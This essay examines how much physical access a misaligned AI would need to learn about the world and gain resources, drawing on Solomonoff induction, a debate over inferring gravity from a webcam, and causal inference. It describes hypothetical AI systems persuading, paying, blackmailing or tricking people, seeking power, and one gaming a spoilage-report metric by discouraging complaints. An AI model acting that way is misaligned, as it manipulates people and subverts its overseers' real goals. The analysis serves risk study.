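# How much access to the physical world a misaligned AI would need in order to learn about it, and whether it could obtain further resources

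## The two questions and the terms they need

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The term covers both a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings in training and a hypothetical, far more capable system that works against human interests. Researchers who worry about the more dangerous systems disagree about how much physical access such a system would need to learn how the world behaves. Physical access means any way of sensing or changing the physical world, whether directly or through people and machines that act for the system. They also disagree about whether the system would seek further resources, such as money, computing power, equipment and human labour, and whether it could get them.

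An imaginary case illustrates both questions. A dairy wholesaler runs a language model on a rented server. The model is a program that learned from a very large body of text to answer questions and write messages. Employees at a cold store exchange messages with it. It has no camera, thermometer, arm or bank account. The developers meant it to help keep the milk fit to drink, but training gave it the slightly different goal of keeping the number of spoilage reports low. What could this system find out about the cold store, and what further resources could it obtain?

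The system could learn a fair amount in general terms from textbooks in its training data, which describe how fast bacteria multiply in milk at different temperatures and how compressors tend to fail. It could not learn from them what the temperature on the third shelf was this morning. It has no money to obtain things with, but people read its messages, and if it writes that someone should check the door seal, someone may well do so.

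### Degrees of access

The cold-store system has less access than some AI systems and more than others. Five degrees cover most of what people argue about.

With a *fixed dataset*, a system has only what people collected before a certain date. Most language models start out this way. Developers seldom train a large model further, because doing so is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes the result as a strict cutoff date that holds until the next release. *Live internet reading* adds whatever people have posted since, such as current train delays. Both supply passive data, meaning recordings, text and measurements that the system receives without having chosen what was measured. Data found through a search engine is still passive, because the system chooses which pages to read but other people chose what to measure.

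A system with the *ability to request measurements* can choose what is measured. A householder abroad who asks a neighbour to read the gas meter has this ability, and the cold-store system would have it if employees photographed a dial whenever it asked. The *ability to pay or persuade people to act* goes further, because the neighbour can also turn the gas off. A system with this ability can make an intervention, which is a deliberate change to some part of the world, made to see what follows. An experiment is a planned set of interventions, such as moving half the milk to a colder shelf and comparing the two halves after a week. Finally, *control of instruments or robots* removes the need for the neighbour, who might have refused, forgotten or misread the dial. A householder has this control over a thermostat that can be set by phone. Engineers have it over space probes, which they fit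 with general-purpose equipment that they can operate from Earth, so that a new idea for an experiment does not require a new spacecraft.

A system need not pass through these in order. A factory robot may control an arm and have no internet connection, while the cold-store system, which can only exchange text, already has some ability to persuade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, make this point in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and asking people as ways to get their help. Its early examples are language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a model whose output drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade is weak evidence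 for anything more than how widely text can reach people, since by their account the model was not trying to gather a crowd.

Since early 2026, a marketplace called RentAHuman has offered this sort of help. It lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hire people to inspect a storefront or collect a package, and the company claims more than 787,000 profiles. The news site The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported offers of payment for photographs and restaurant reviews, and judged the platform to be probably a gimmick. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* added that some jobs reportedly drew many applicants but no finished work, and that humans rather than AI agents often seemed to be setting up the tasks. The channel therefore exists, but it is much less clear how much an AI system could get done through it, and the number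 of profiles does not help settle that.

### Law and state

A law is a general rule of how things behave, and a state is how particular things stand at a given time. The textbook on bacteria provides knowledge of laws, while the missing shelf temperature is part of a state. *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (Kiefer, 2014) quotes the Nobel speech of the physicist Eugene Wigner, who credited Newton's age with discovering this distinction. Wigner called the laws precise beyond anything reasonable and said of the initial conditions, his name for the state at the start, that "we know virtually nothing about the latter."

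Newton's second law shows the split. For a body of mass *m* at position *x* it reads

*m* · d²*x*/d*t*² = *F*.

The equation is the same for a milk bottle and a moon. It determines the body's whole path under a known force *F*, but the body's position and velocity at one moment must come from outside the equation. Laws can be this short because physicists leave so much of the world's detail to starting values like these. In an extract reprinted in *Classic texts* (Brading and Castellani, 2009), Wigner called this separation an artifice in which people attribute the complicated part of the world to something they call accidental, and simple laws govern what remains.

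It is tempting to think that a good enough grasp of the laws would make up for stale knowledge of the state. In many systems it does not, because small errors grow. Kiefer's examples are the weather and the double pendulum, both of which follow deterministic laws and both of which defeat long-range prediction. In the textbook form of such chaos, an initial error ε becomes roughly ε·e^(λ*t*) after time *t*, where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance δ, which happens at

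*t* = (1/λ) · ln(δ/ε).

Halving the initial error therefore extends the forecast by a fixed amount of time, (ln 2)/λ, however good the measurement already was. If errors double every two days, instruments twice as precise add two days. To keep forecasting, a forecaster has to keep measuring. Errors grow at very different rates in different systems, and Kiefer puts the limit for predicting the motion of the planets and asteroids at about four million years.

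The division also appears in AI systems used for daily weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learning model called AIFS. According to ECMWF's documentation, the single-forecast version was trained on reconstructed weather records for 1979 to 2022, then on more recent data. From this data it learned something like a law, a general rule for how one weather pattern turns into the next. That rule alone cannot produce tomorrow's forecast for Paris. AIFS also needs the current state of the atmosphere, so every six hours it takes in a new estimate based on an earlier short forecast and around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF 2025).

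In a 2026 ECMWF technical memorandum, Niels Bormann and colleagues withheld one group of observations at a time (weather stations, balloons and aircraft in one run, satellite microwave readings in another) and compared AIFS with ECMWF's older model, which computes the weather from the equations of physics. Both forecasts got worse, but AIFS's worsened more for most of the groups. In the tropics the percentage rise in its error could be double that of the physics-based model, although AIFS remained the better forecaster overall. They suggest two possible reasons. One is a weakness of the method, since a machine-learning model may do badly on inputs that look unlike its training data. The other is more relevant to physical access. When a model makes fewer errors of its own, errors in the starting state account for a larger share of the total. On that reading, the better a model represents the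 law, the more its forecasts benefit from fresh information about the state.

Google's weather researchers have been paying for freshness too. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe a model that predicts the next six hours of weather from the two six-hour windows before it. In symbols it learns

p(*W*ₙ₊₁ | *W*ₙ, *W*ₙ₋₁),

where each *W* stands for the weather in one window. The learned distribution p plays the part of the law, and the two windows to the right of the bar are the state. The usual global estimate of the atmosphere is between 6 and 12 hours old by the time a forecaster can use it. Rasp and colleagues therefore added hourly satellite images that arrive after about one hour, and their forecasts improved at short range, most of all for things that change quickly, such as rain.

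Facts about people and institutions also go out of date, and they change suddenly. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact such as "the governor of Pennsylvania" as a function of time that holds one value for a while and then switches. A fact has drifted if its value now differs from its value at the model's training cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues put 3,511 questions about such facts to six fairly small language models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, the oldest model, Llama 2, named Tom Wolf, who was governor at its cutoff, instead of Josh Shapiro. The wording of such answers doesn't warn the reader that they are out of date. Detectors that looked for signs of uncertainty or error scored only 0.49 to 0.57 at picking out drifted facts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A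 detector trained to find drifted facts from the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95, so that activity contained usable information about drift that did not show in the answers.

A training dataset can underrepresent recent information even from before its cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, on medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. A plausible explanation is that newer guidelines have had less time to be cited and summarized, so they appear less often in the training text.

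Many current systems can search the web, which fixes some of this, but only for things somebody has measured and posted. A system can find the governor of Pennsylvania on thousands of pages, but no page lists what is on the third shelf of the cold store, so the system has to ask.

### Three claims about resources

People who say that a misaligned AI would gather resources usually mean that it would want more resources, that it could get them, and that they would be enough for its goal.

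To say that a system wants something means only that its behaviour works towards it, whether or not the system feels anything. Resources are instrumental goals, which are things wanted because they help to reach another goal. People mine a great deal of copper, though few care about it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the parallel in *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, arguing that an AI with no interest in the physical world could still have uses for matter and energy. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines the broader idea of a convergent instrumental goal as something useful for a wide range of final goals.

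A resource can be useful to an agent without the agent wanting it. A second language would help most people with most of their plans, yet many never learn one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that writers on AI risk tend to slide from the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue it. The mathematical theorems about resource-seeking agents bear only on the first claim.

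A system can want a resource and fail to get it. Suppose the cold-store system works towards a second compressor because fewer breakdowns would mean fewer spoilage reports. It writes a persuasive request, but the manager says no. A system can also get resources it doesn't want, as when a company gives it a spending account that it doesn't use.

Getting more resources also doesn't guarantee having enough. The manager might sign and the second compressor might arrive, but a power cut could then stop both machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that having more of a resource does not automatically improve the outcome, because the resource may be irrelevant or expensive, or may bring constraints and risks. Some goals also depend on things money can't buy. If the system needs to know whether a new carton keeps milk fresh for six months under real storage conditions, it could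 buy a thousand cartons, but the direct test would still take six months.

The resources a system needs depend on its goal, and it may need very few. The cold-store system's actual goal is a low number of reports. It might achieve this with no compressor and no money, by answering each complaint in a way that discourages the next one. A misaligned system like this does harm without gathering any resources, which is a reason to separate the claim about resources from the question of whether misalignment is dangerous.

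### Two positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a sufficiently capable system would need little contact with the world. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* grants that the system would still have to wait for some results, but argues that better thinking can replace many tests. In the boldest version of this view, a few video frames of a falling apple would take the system a long way towards working out the laws of gravity. They also argue that it could get whatever else it lacked through the people it can reach and the machines it can operate.

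On the opposing view, knowledge and resources both come from slow, contested work in the world, because trials take time, machines have to be built and other people have a say. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accordingly group AI with electricity and the internet. In a passage that a critic quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they stress how slowly and uncertainly past technologies spread and how much institutions shape the result.

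## Theory: how much can be inferred from a few observations

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable mind could learn a great deal from a small amount of data. The story is the origin of the claim that a few frames of a falling apple would take an AI a long way towards working out the laws of gravity. The mathematics behind the argument is sound, but its application to the apple is much more doubtful.

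### The story and the apple

In the story the average person would score 140 on present-day IQ tests, and physicists as able as Einstein are fairly common. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People read each change as a bit, the smallest unit of information, which has only two possible values. After a month and a half the changes stop, and the astronomers have a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell:

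32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

That is half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph.

Nobody tells the humans what the grid depicts. They notice that neighbouring cells hold similar values, as they would in a picture, and spend years looking for short rules that predict one part of the grid from another. To guard against rules that only fit what they have already seen, they show bright students the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. The winning theory is that the grid is a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits this theory, with the objects slightly moved. The third shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. By the end, the humans have outwitted the senders, who run the simulation the humans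 live in.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a minute part of the information that reached his senses. He then imagines a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, watching our own world through a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would "invent General Relativity as a hypothesis". General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time. It replaced Newton's theory, in which masses pull on each other across a distance. Yudkowsky allows that the system might rate Newton's theory as more likely, but he says relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

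So the system would be considering the theory as a hypothesis, but would not yet have concluded that it was true. Yudkowsky adds that the system might guess the theory from a single frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

### How much one bit can settle

Yudkowsky describes his imagined system as Bayesian, which means that it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses A and B and an observation D, the rule is

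P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

The left side gives the odds after the observation. They equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of D's probability under A to its probability under B. A gambler who faintly suspects that a coin has two heads might start with odds of 1 to 1,024. A head is certain if the coin has two heads and has a chance of one half if the coin is fair, so every head doubles the odds. After ten heads in a row the odds are even, and after twenty they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the two-headed coin.

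There is a limit to how fast this can go. Suppose that a share *p* of the remaining probability belongs to hypotheses that predict a 1 as the next bit, and the rest belongs to hypotheses that predict a 0. If a 1 arrives, which happens with probability *p*, the observer discards the share 1 − *p*. If a 0 arrives, the observer discards *p*. The share that the observer can expect to discard is therefore

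*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = ½, where it equals one half. A surprising bit can eliminate far more than that, but surprising bits are rare, and on average they do not beat the limit. Yudkowsky states the same limit in the story. He agrees with people who object that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, and replies that they imagine the ceiling to be far lower than it is.

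For example, suppose someone can write a physical theory in 1,000 bytes of some exact language. A byte is eight bits, so the theory is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. Each bit of relevant evidence can halve the number of possibilities, so an observer needs about 8,000 bits to single out the theory. One grid in the story holds more than 500 times that many bits.

The result then depends on how many of the bits are relevant. Yudkowsky himself says that repetition adds nothing to a message, and that a bit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. A rough count for the apple shows how much these conditions matter. If the webcam locates the apple to one part in 1,000 both across and down the picture, each coordinate gives about 10 bits, and three frames give six coordinates, or 60 bits. Four of the six are needed to determine the apple's state, meaning where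 it was and how fast it was moving. Only the other two, about 20 bits, are evidence about the law. Twenty bits would reduce the candidates by a factor of about a million, which is impressive for a tenth of a second of video, but the remaining 7,980 bits would have to come from other things in the picture or from what the system believed before it looked.

### Solomonoff induction

The ceiling Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the evidence and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

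The method treats each possible explanation of some data as a computer program that prints the data. Every program starts with a weight that halves for each extra bit of its length. The method drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with an observation, and it predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain. In symbols, the probability of seeing the data *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)),

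where the sum runs over all the programs *p* whose output begins with *x* (leaving out copies that differ only in useless padding). A theory of 8,000 bits starts with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, and 8,000 relevant bits of evidence are what it takes to make up that handicap.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method makes few mistakes. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data, which mathematicians call the data's Kolmogorov complexity. For data without any element of chance, Rathmanner and Hutter give the bound as

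Σ |1 − *M*(*x*ₜ | earlier data)| ≤ *K* · ln 2,

with the sum taken over all times *t*, for ever. Each term is the probability that the method failed to give to the symbol that actually came next. With *K* = 8,000 the terms add up to at most 5,545. A prediction that gives the true symbol less than an even chance adds at least one half to the sum, so the method can make at most about 11,000 such predictions in an endless stream of data. A similar bound on squared errors covers worlds that contain chance.

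However, *K* is the complexity of the whole environment, including its state as well as its laws. A program that prints a video of an apple has to describe the apple, the room, the light and the camera. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a sequence that repeats one image, whose complexity is about a million bits. Their bound allows several hundred thousand errors in total, because the method has to learn the image. After the method has seen the image once, the bound on all future errors drops almost to zero, because a very short program can copy what came before. Most of the million bits describe the image, so a learner that has absorbed them may have learned nothing about gravity.

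The bound also applies to errors over the long run, so it does not guarantee anything about the third frame. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For short sequences, the predictions depend heavily on the language the programs are written in, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any continuation, some language would make the method predict that continuation. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an even stronger result by Leike and Hutter, that any behavior in any environment counts as optimal for some choice of language. The choice of language affects predictions less as data accumulate.

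No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts sequences, a second program can generate a sequence that the first never learns. At each step, the second program runs the first, finds a symbol to which the first gives a chance of 50% or less, and makes that the next symbol. No program can therefore eventually learn every pattern that a computer can generate, whereas Solomonoff's method does.

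A computer can approximate Solomonoff induction by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't determine how close the approximation is. Using the method to choose actions is harder. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that no finite computation can approximate the standard form of AIXI, an idealized agent that uses Solomonoff induction to decide what to do.

How good would an approximation have to be? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that come very close to the ideal. They let η stand for the shortfall in such a predictor's average score, measured in bits. In an environment of complexity *K*, the worst-case error is then of order

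*K* + η · 2^*K*,

and they proved that no cleverer analysis can remove the second term. For *K* = 8,000 the number 2^*K* has more than 2,400 digits, so even a minute shortfall destroys the guarantee. Their proof uses a predictor that matches the ideal everywhere except after one very improbable opening sequence, where it guesses at random for a long time. Its average score hardly suffers, because that opening almost never occurs. In a world that does begin that way, the predictor fails badly.

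Li and Teng also found that the extra error was only of order η when averaged over environments weighted by their prior probability. Approximation therefore adds little error in the kinds of world that the learner's prior favours, but could add a great deal in complicated worlds that have very low prior probability. A system that has seen nothing of our world cannot be sure which kind it is in. Training on data from our world would help, because the extra error stays small as long as the environments the system meets were not much rarer in training than in use.

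Yudkowsky writes that he would bet against even a superintelligence coming close to the theoretical limit on what can be inferred from data, though not at extreme odds. His argument depends only on there being a large gap between what people infer from data and what a better reasoner could.

### A test with human solvers

Some readers of the story wondered whether real minds could do anything like what its humans do, and one organised a test. *contest an alien message* published a file of unknown origin and gave anyone who wanted to try about two weeks to find the process that had produced it. One participant noticed that the file's 134,080 bits made sense as 2,095 numbers in a standard computer format. Others noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one and that many came in pairs such as 1.15 and −1.15. Two days after the start, somebody posted a program of about a dozen lines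 that reproduced the file exactly. The program starts with three numbers and works along the list. If either of the next two numbers, *x* and *y*, has an absolute value greater than 2, it adds half of *x* to the end of the list. Otherwise it adds *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*.

In *alien message contest solution*, the organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but also admitted that the puzzle had been too easy. It used a number format that programmers use every day, a weakness that a sceptical participant also complained about. More importantly for the apple example, the file contained every number the process had ever produced, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements from a much larger system. The contest therefore supports the claim that people can recover a short rule from a complete record of its output, but it is little help in judging what they could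 recover from a fragment.

The length of a rule determines how much data a perfect reasoner needs, but it does not by itself determine how much work it takes to find the rule. The program behind a later puzzle, *Challenge*, is about as long as the one in the contest, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run, and its author expected solvers to find the puzzle extremely hard. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible texts of 8,000 bits, so any real reasoner needs some way of finding good theories without trying them all.

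### What a webcam can register

About fifteen years after the story appeared, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply, arguing against a stronger claim than the one in Yudkowsky's text. Titotal takes the passage to mean that three frames would lead the system to give Newton's theory a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would lead it to give relativity a fairly high one. Titotal acknowledges a milder reading, in which the system would merely think up the equations, as mathematicians think up geometries that nobody needs. But titotal is interested in whether the frames would give the system knowledge it could use.

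The reply begins by granting that the first few frames are worth a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre shift more than those near its edge, and a clever observer could work out from this that it is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes acceleration visible. With heights *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ in three frames a time τ apart, the acceleration is

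*a* = (*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁) / τ².

At 30 frames a second, gravity makes the expression in brackets about 1.1 centimetres in size, which any webcam can detect. But frame 21 only shows the same constant acceleration as the previous twenty. In Yudkowsky's own story, the physicists likewise learn almost nothing new after the third grid. More pixels don't help either if they all record the same thing. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is hardly more informative than a toy one.

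A constant downward acceleration also agrees with many theories besides Newton's. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything equally through some property unrelated to mass. Perhaps things just accelerate downwards unless something stops them. Newton's theory attributes the fall to a body outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which a reasoner who prefers simple explanations might well find implausible. A system that had guessed that masses attract each other would still have to choose between a force that weakens with the square of the distance, one that weakens with the cube, and many others. To choose, it would need to see the force change with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million, which is far too small a change to measure with a camera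 that locates the apple to one part in 1,000.

The two pictures titotal used to illustrate the post, one of an apple and one of grass, support the same point. Both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could have found a trace of either law in the pictures, because neither law played a part in making them.

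In principle a system could avoid the problem of the unseen Earth by watching two apples attract each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them as

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move

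½ · *a* · *t*² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres,

or 1.3 nanometres. The post's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, apparently because titotal carried the number for the force over without dividing by the mass. The same slip lies behind the post's estimate that the apples would take five days to collide in empty space, when they would take a little over one.

A webcam still could not detect the attraction between the apples. If the picture is a metre wide and has 1,920 pixels across, one pixel covers about half a millimetre, roughly 400,000 times the distance each apple moves in ten seconds. A falling apple crosses the picture in only about half a second, and in that time the attraction would shift it by a thirtieth of the width of a hydrogen atom.

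Watching for longer is a slow way to make up for a coarse instrument. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so getting from a millimetre down to a nanometre takes a trillion measurements, or more than a thousand years of video at 30 frames a second. Averaging also cannot remove an error that always points the same way. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the gravity of another apple beside it, and titotal points out that the two apples might change the flow of air so that it nudges them together every time.

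Henry Cavendish got around these difficulties in 1798 by hanging a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, so that the Earth's pull could not turn it, and bringing heavy balls close to the small ones. By titotal's account, each heavy ball weighed about 160 kilograms. At the same distance, a ball of that weight pulls 1,600 times as hard as an apple. An enclosure kept out draughts. By moving the heavy balls from one side of the small ones to the other, Cavendish could see how far their pull turned the rod. Scientists call this isolating a variable, which means arranging things so that only the quantity they care about changes. It requires an intervention, which is impossible with only a webcam.

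The difference between Einstein's theory and Newton's is even harder to detect. For an object falling near the ground, relativity alters Newton's predictions by around one part in a billion. The classic evidence came from much larger bodies. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates around the Sun, slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The post gives the excess as 38 arcseconds a century, which was the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859; the modern value is 43. Both are about a hundredth of a degree a century, and astronomers needed generations of telescope records to establish the discrepancy. The other test that titotal mentions, the bending of starlight by the Sun, required photographs taken during an eclipse.

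### Answers to the reply

People who side with Yudkowsky can answer that a preference for simplicity makes up for much of the missing data. Solomonoff's weighting favours compact laws, and the laws of gravity are compact. Simplicity even gives a reason to prefer an inverse-square law. In three-dimensional space, an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its strength falls by the same factor. A system that had explored enough mathematics might have thought of such a law, and of relativity, before it saw an apple.

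This defends what Yudkowsky wrote, but if the system would be considering relativity anyway, the three frames have contributed almost nothing to its doing so. The frames also cannot determine how relativity ranks against Newton's theory, because both predict the same pixels. Their relative weight still depends on the choice of language. Einstein's equation fits on one line in a language that already has symbols for the curvature of space, but takes far more room in a language that has to define them. And if the task is only to predict the fall, "things accelerate downwards" is shorter than either theory.

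A better answer is that a real photograph contains much more than the 20 bits that the apple's motion supplies. A picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds 24 million bits, so it would be enough if one bit in 3,000 were relevant. Shadows show where the light comes from. Drops of water on the apple bend the light passing through them, and the lens leaves coloured fringes along sharp edges.

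titotal considers two examples of this kind and finds that both soon run into unknowns. From the way grass bends, a system might infer a downward force and some stiffness in the blades, but it would not know their mass or density, and it could not see the structures inside them that hold them up. A camera also reduces the whole spectrum of light to three numbers per pixel. A system that somehow reconstructed the spectrum would have to relate it to temperature, a quantity it had never come across. These examples don't prove that the rest of the picture is useless. A strong reasoner might get quite far with optics. But facts about light and surfaces are a poor substitute for a measurement of gravity, and nobody has counted how many of the 24 million bits bear on the laws at issue.

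For actual AI systems, the most important answer is that they can look physics up. The reply accepts that no real system would be as deprived as one with two or three frames. To include existing knowledge in Solomonoff's framework, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest placing everything already known, up to the whole of science, in front of the new data. The relevant program is then the shortest one that can use that knowledge, and its length may be far less than *K*. To single out general relativity, a system with a physics textbook needs only enough evidence to identify the right chapter, not 8,000 bits. Prior knowledge on that scale also makes the choice of programming language matter much less.

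The textbook is short, but the measurements behind it took a great deal of physical access. It contains the strength of gravity because Cavendish and his successors measured it, and the evidence for relativity because astronomers followed Mercury and photographed eclipses. Einstein also had far more physics to start from than a falling apple. An AI that reads the textbook benefits from all this work without repeating it. It can probably also find things in existing records that people have missed, since the argument about bits gives no reason to think that human scientists have nearly exhausted their data. But if an effect was too small for any instrument used so far to detect, the records contain no usable bits about it, and by Yudkowsky's own rule a superintelligence would learn nothing about it from them. It might still guess the right law because the law is simple, but somebody would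 have to build a better instrument to test the guess.

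## Theory: what observation and computation cannot settle

Even a perfect record of what happened may not show what caused what. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting state ruin long forecasts, even for someone who knows the laws exactly. Some equations that physicists have known for a century take far too long to solve. Greater intelligence does not remove any of these limits, but an agent that can act on the world can often work around them.

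### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between seeing that something has a value and setting it to that value. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, so anyone who sees it drop should expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Pearl writes the chance of rain when someone sees a low needle as P(rain | needle low), and the chance when someone has pushed the needle down as P(rain | do(needle low)).

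The two can point in opposite directions, as in a medical example from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 250 have a natural resistance to some disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors cannot see who is resistant, but they mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this example only resistant patients have. They end up treating 290 people, and 215 of those are resistant. The records therefore show

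P(survival | drug) = 0.74 and P(survival | no drug) = 0.32,

which makes the drug look excellent. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only the 250 resistant patients would live, and if nobody took it, 400 would:

P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25 and P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.40.

Bareinboim and colleagues represent such a system as a list of mechanisms, one for each variable. Each mechanism computes its variable's value from that variable's causes and outside influences. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. Giving everyone the drug replaces the doctors' rule, which breaks the link between blood pressure and treatment that made the drug look good.

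The problem is easiest to see with two variables. Suppose X and Y always have the same value, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, like two lamps that always go on and off together. At least three mechanisms would produce this pattern.

| Mechanism | What an observer sees | After setting X to 1 | After setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X and Y always agree | Y is always 1 | X is 1 half the time |
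| Y causes X | X and Y always agree | Y is 1 half the time | X is always 1 |
| A hidden coin toss causes both | X and Y always agree | Y is 1 half the time | X is 1 half the time |

Every passive observation is equally probable under all three mechanisms. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds by one each time, and after a billion observations the observer is exactly where they started. A preference for simple theories cannot choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" either, because they are mirror images of the same length. Watching which lamp lights up first would rule out one direction, but not the hidden coin, which might just reach X sooner. (The barometer's needle also moves before the rain.)

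An intervention can distinguish "X causes Y" from the other two hypotheses. If someone sets X to 1 and Y comes out 0, X does not cause Y. Each time Y comes out 1, the odds in favour of "X causes Y" double against each of the other two, so ten such trials in a row multiply those odds by 1,024.

### The causal hierarchy

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such ambiguity is the normal case. They sort questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining covers questions about what would have happened, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of a lower layer almost never determines every answer in a higher one. The exceptions have probability zero when a system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible systems.

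For any system, one can construct a rival that produces the same passive data but responds differently to interventions. When the variables are correlated, the rival can be a system in which one unseen cause sets them all, as in the hidden coin example. Because the rival fits the passive data perfectly, neither more of that data nor more computing power can rule it out. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats this as the precise form of the old saying that correlation doesn't imply causation, since it never does without further assumptions.

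The number of causal structures that fit the same observations grows quickly with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers *n* variables, where one follows a coin toss and each of the others copies one other variable, with every chain of copying leading back to the coin. A passive observer sees only that all the variables agree. There are *n*^(*n*−1) ways to arrange the copying, so with ten variables a billion different systems produce identical data. Forcing one variable to 0 shows which others copy it, directly or through intermediaries, and doing this to each variable in turn reveals the whole arrangement.

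Experiments leave open some questions about imagining, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Suppose that half the treated patients in a trial survive, and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save one type of patient and kill equally many of another type. A treated patient who died would have died anyway if the treatment does nothing, but would have lived without it if it kills patients of that type. As Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can rerun the trial on the same people without the treatment. For an agent deciding what to do next, the gap between doing and imagining usually matters less than the one between seeing and doing, since its choice depends on what its actions would bring about.

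### What assumptions can add

The theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about how the system works. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that the doctors decided by blood pressure and otherwise by chance. Treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure are then comparable, and the analyst can work out the effect of treating everyone from the records alone. All the treated patients with high blood pressure survived, and so did 1.64% of the treated patients without it. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of all patients, so

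P(survival | do(drug)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25,

which is the right answer. The analyst's knowledge of how the doctors made their decisions, however, came from outside the records. If the doctors had also favoured patients who looked strong, and nobody had written that down, the same calculation could have given a wrong answer without any warning.

Emadi shows that, in general, a learner can work out the effects of interventions from passive data if it knows which variables directly cause which, there are no hidden causes, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Knowing the form of the mechanisms can also help. For example, if an effect is a multiple of its cause plus independent noise, and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, the learner can tell from the data which variable is the cause.

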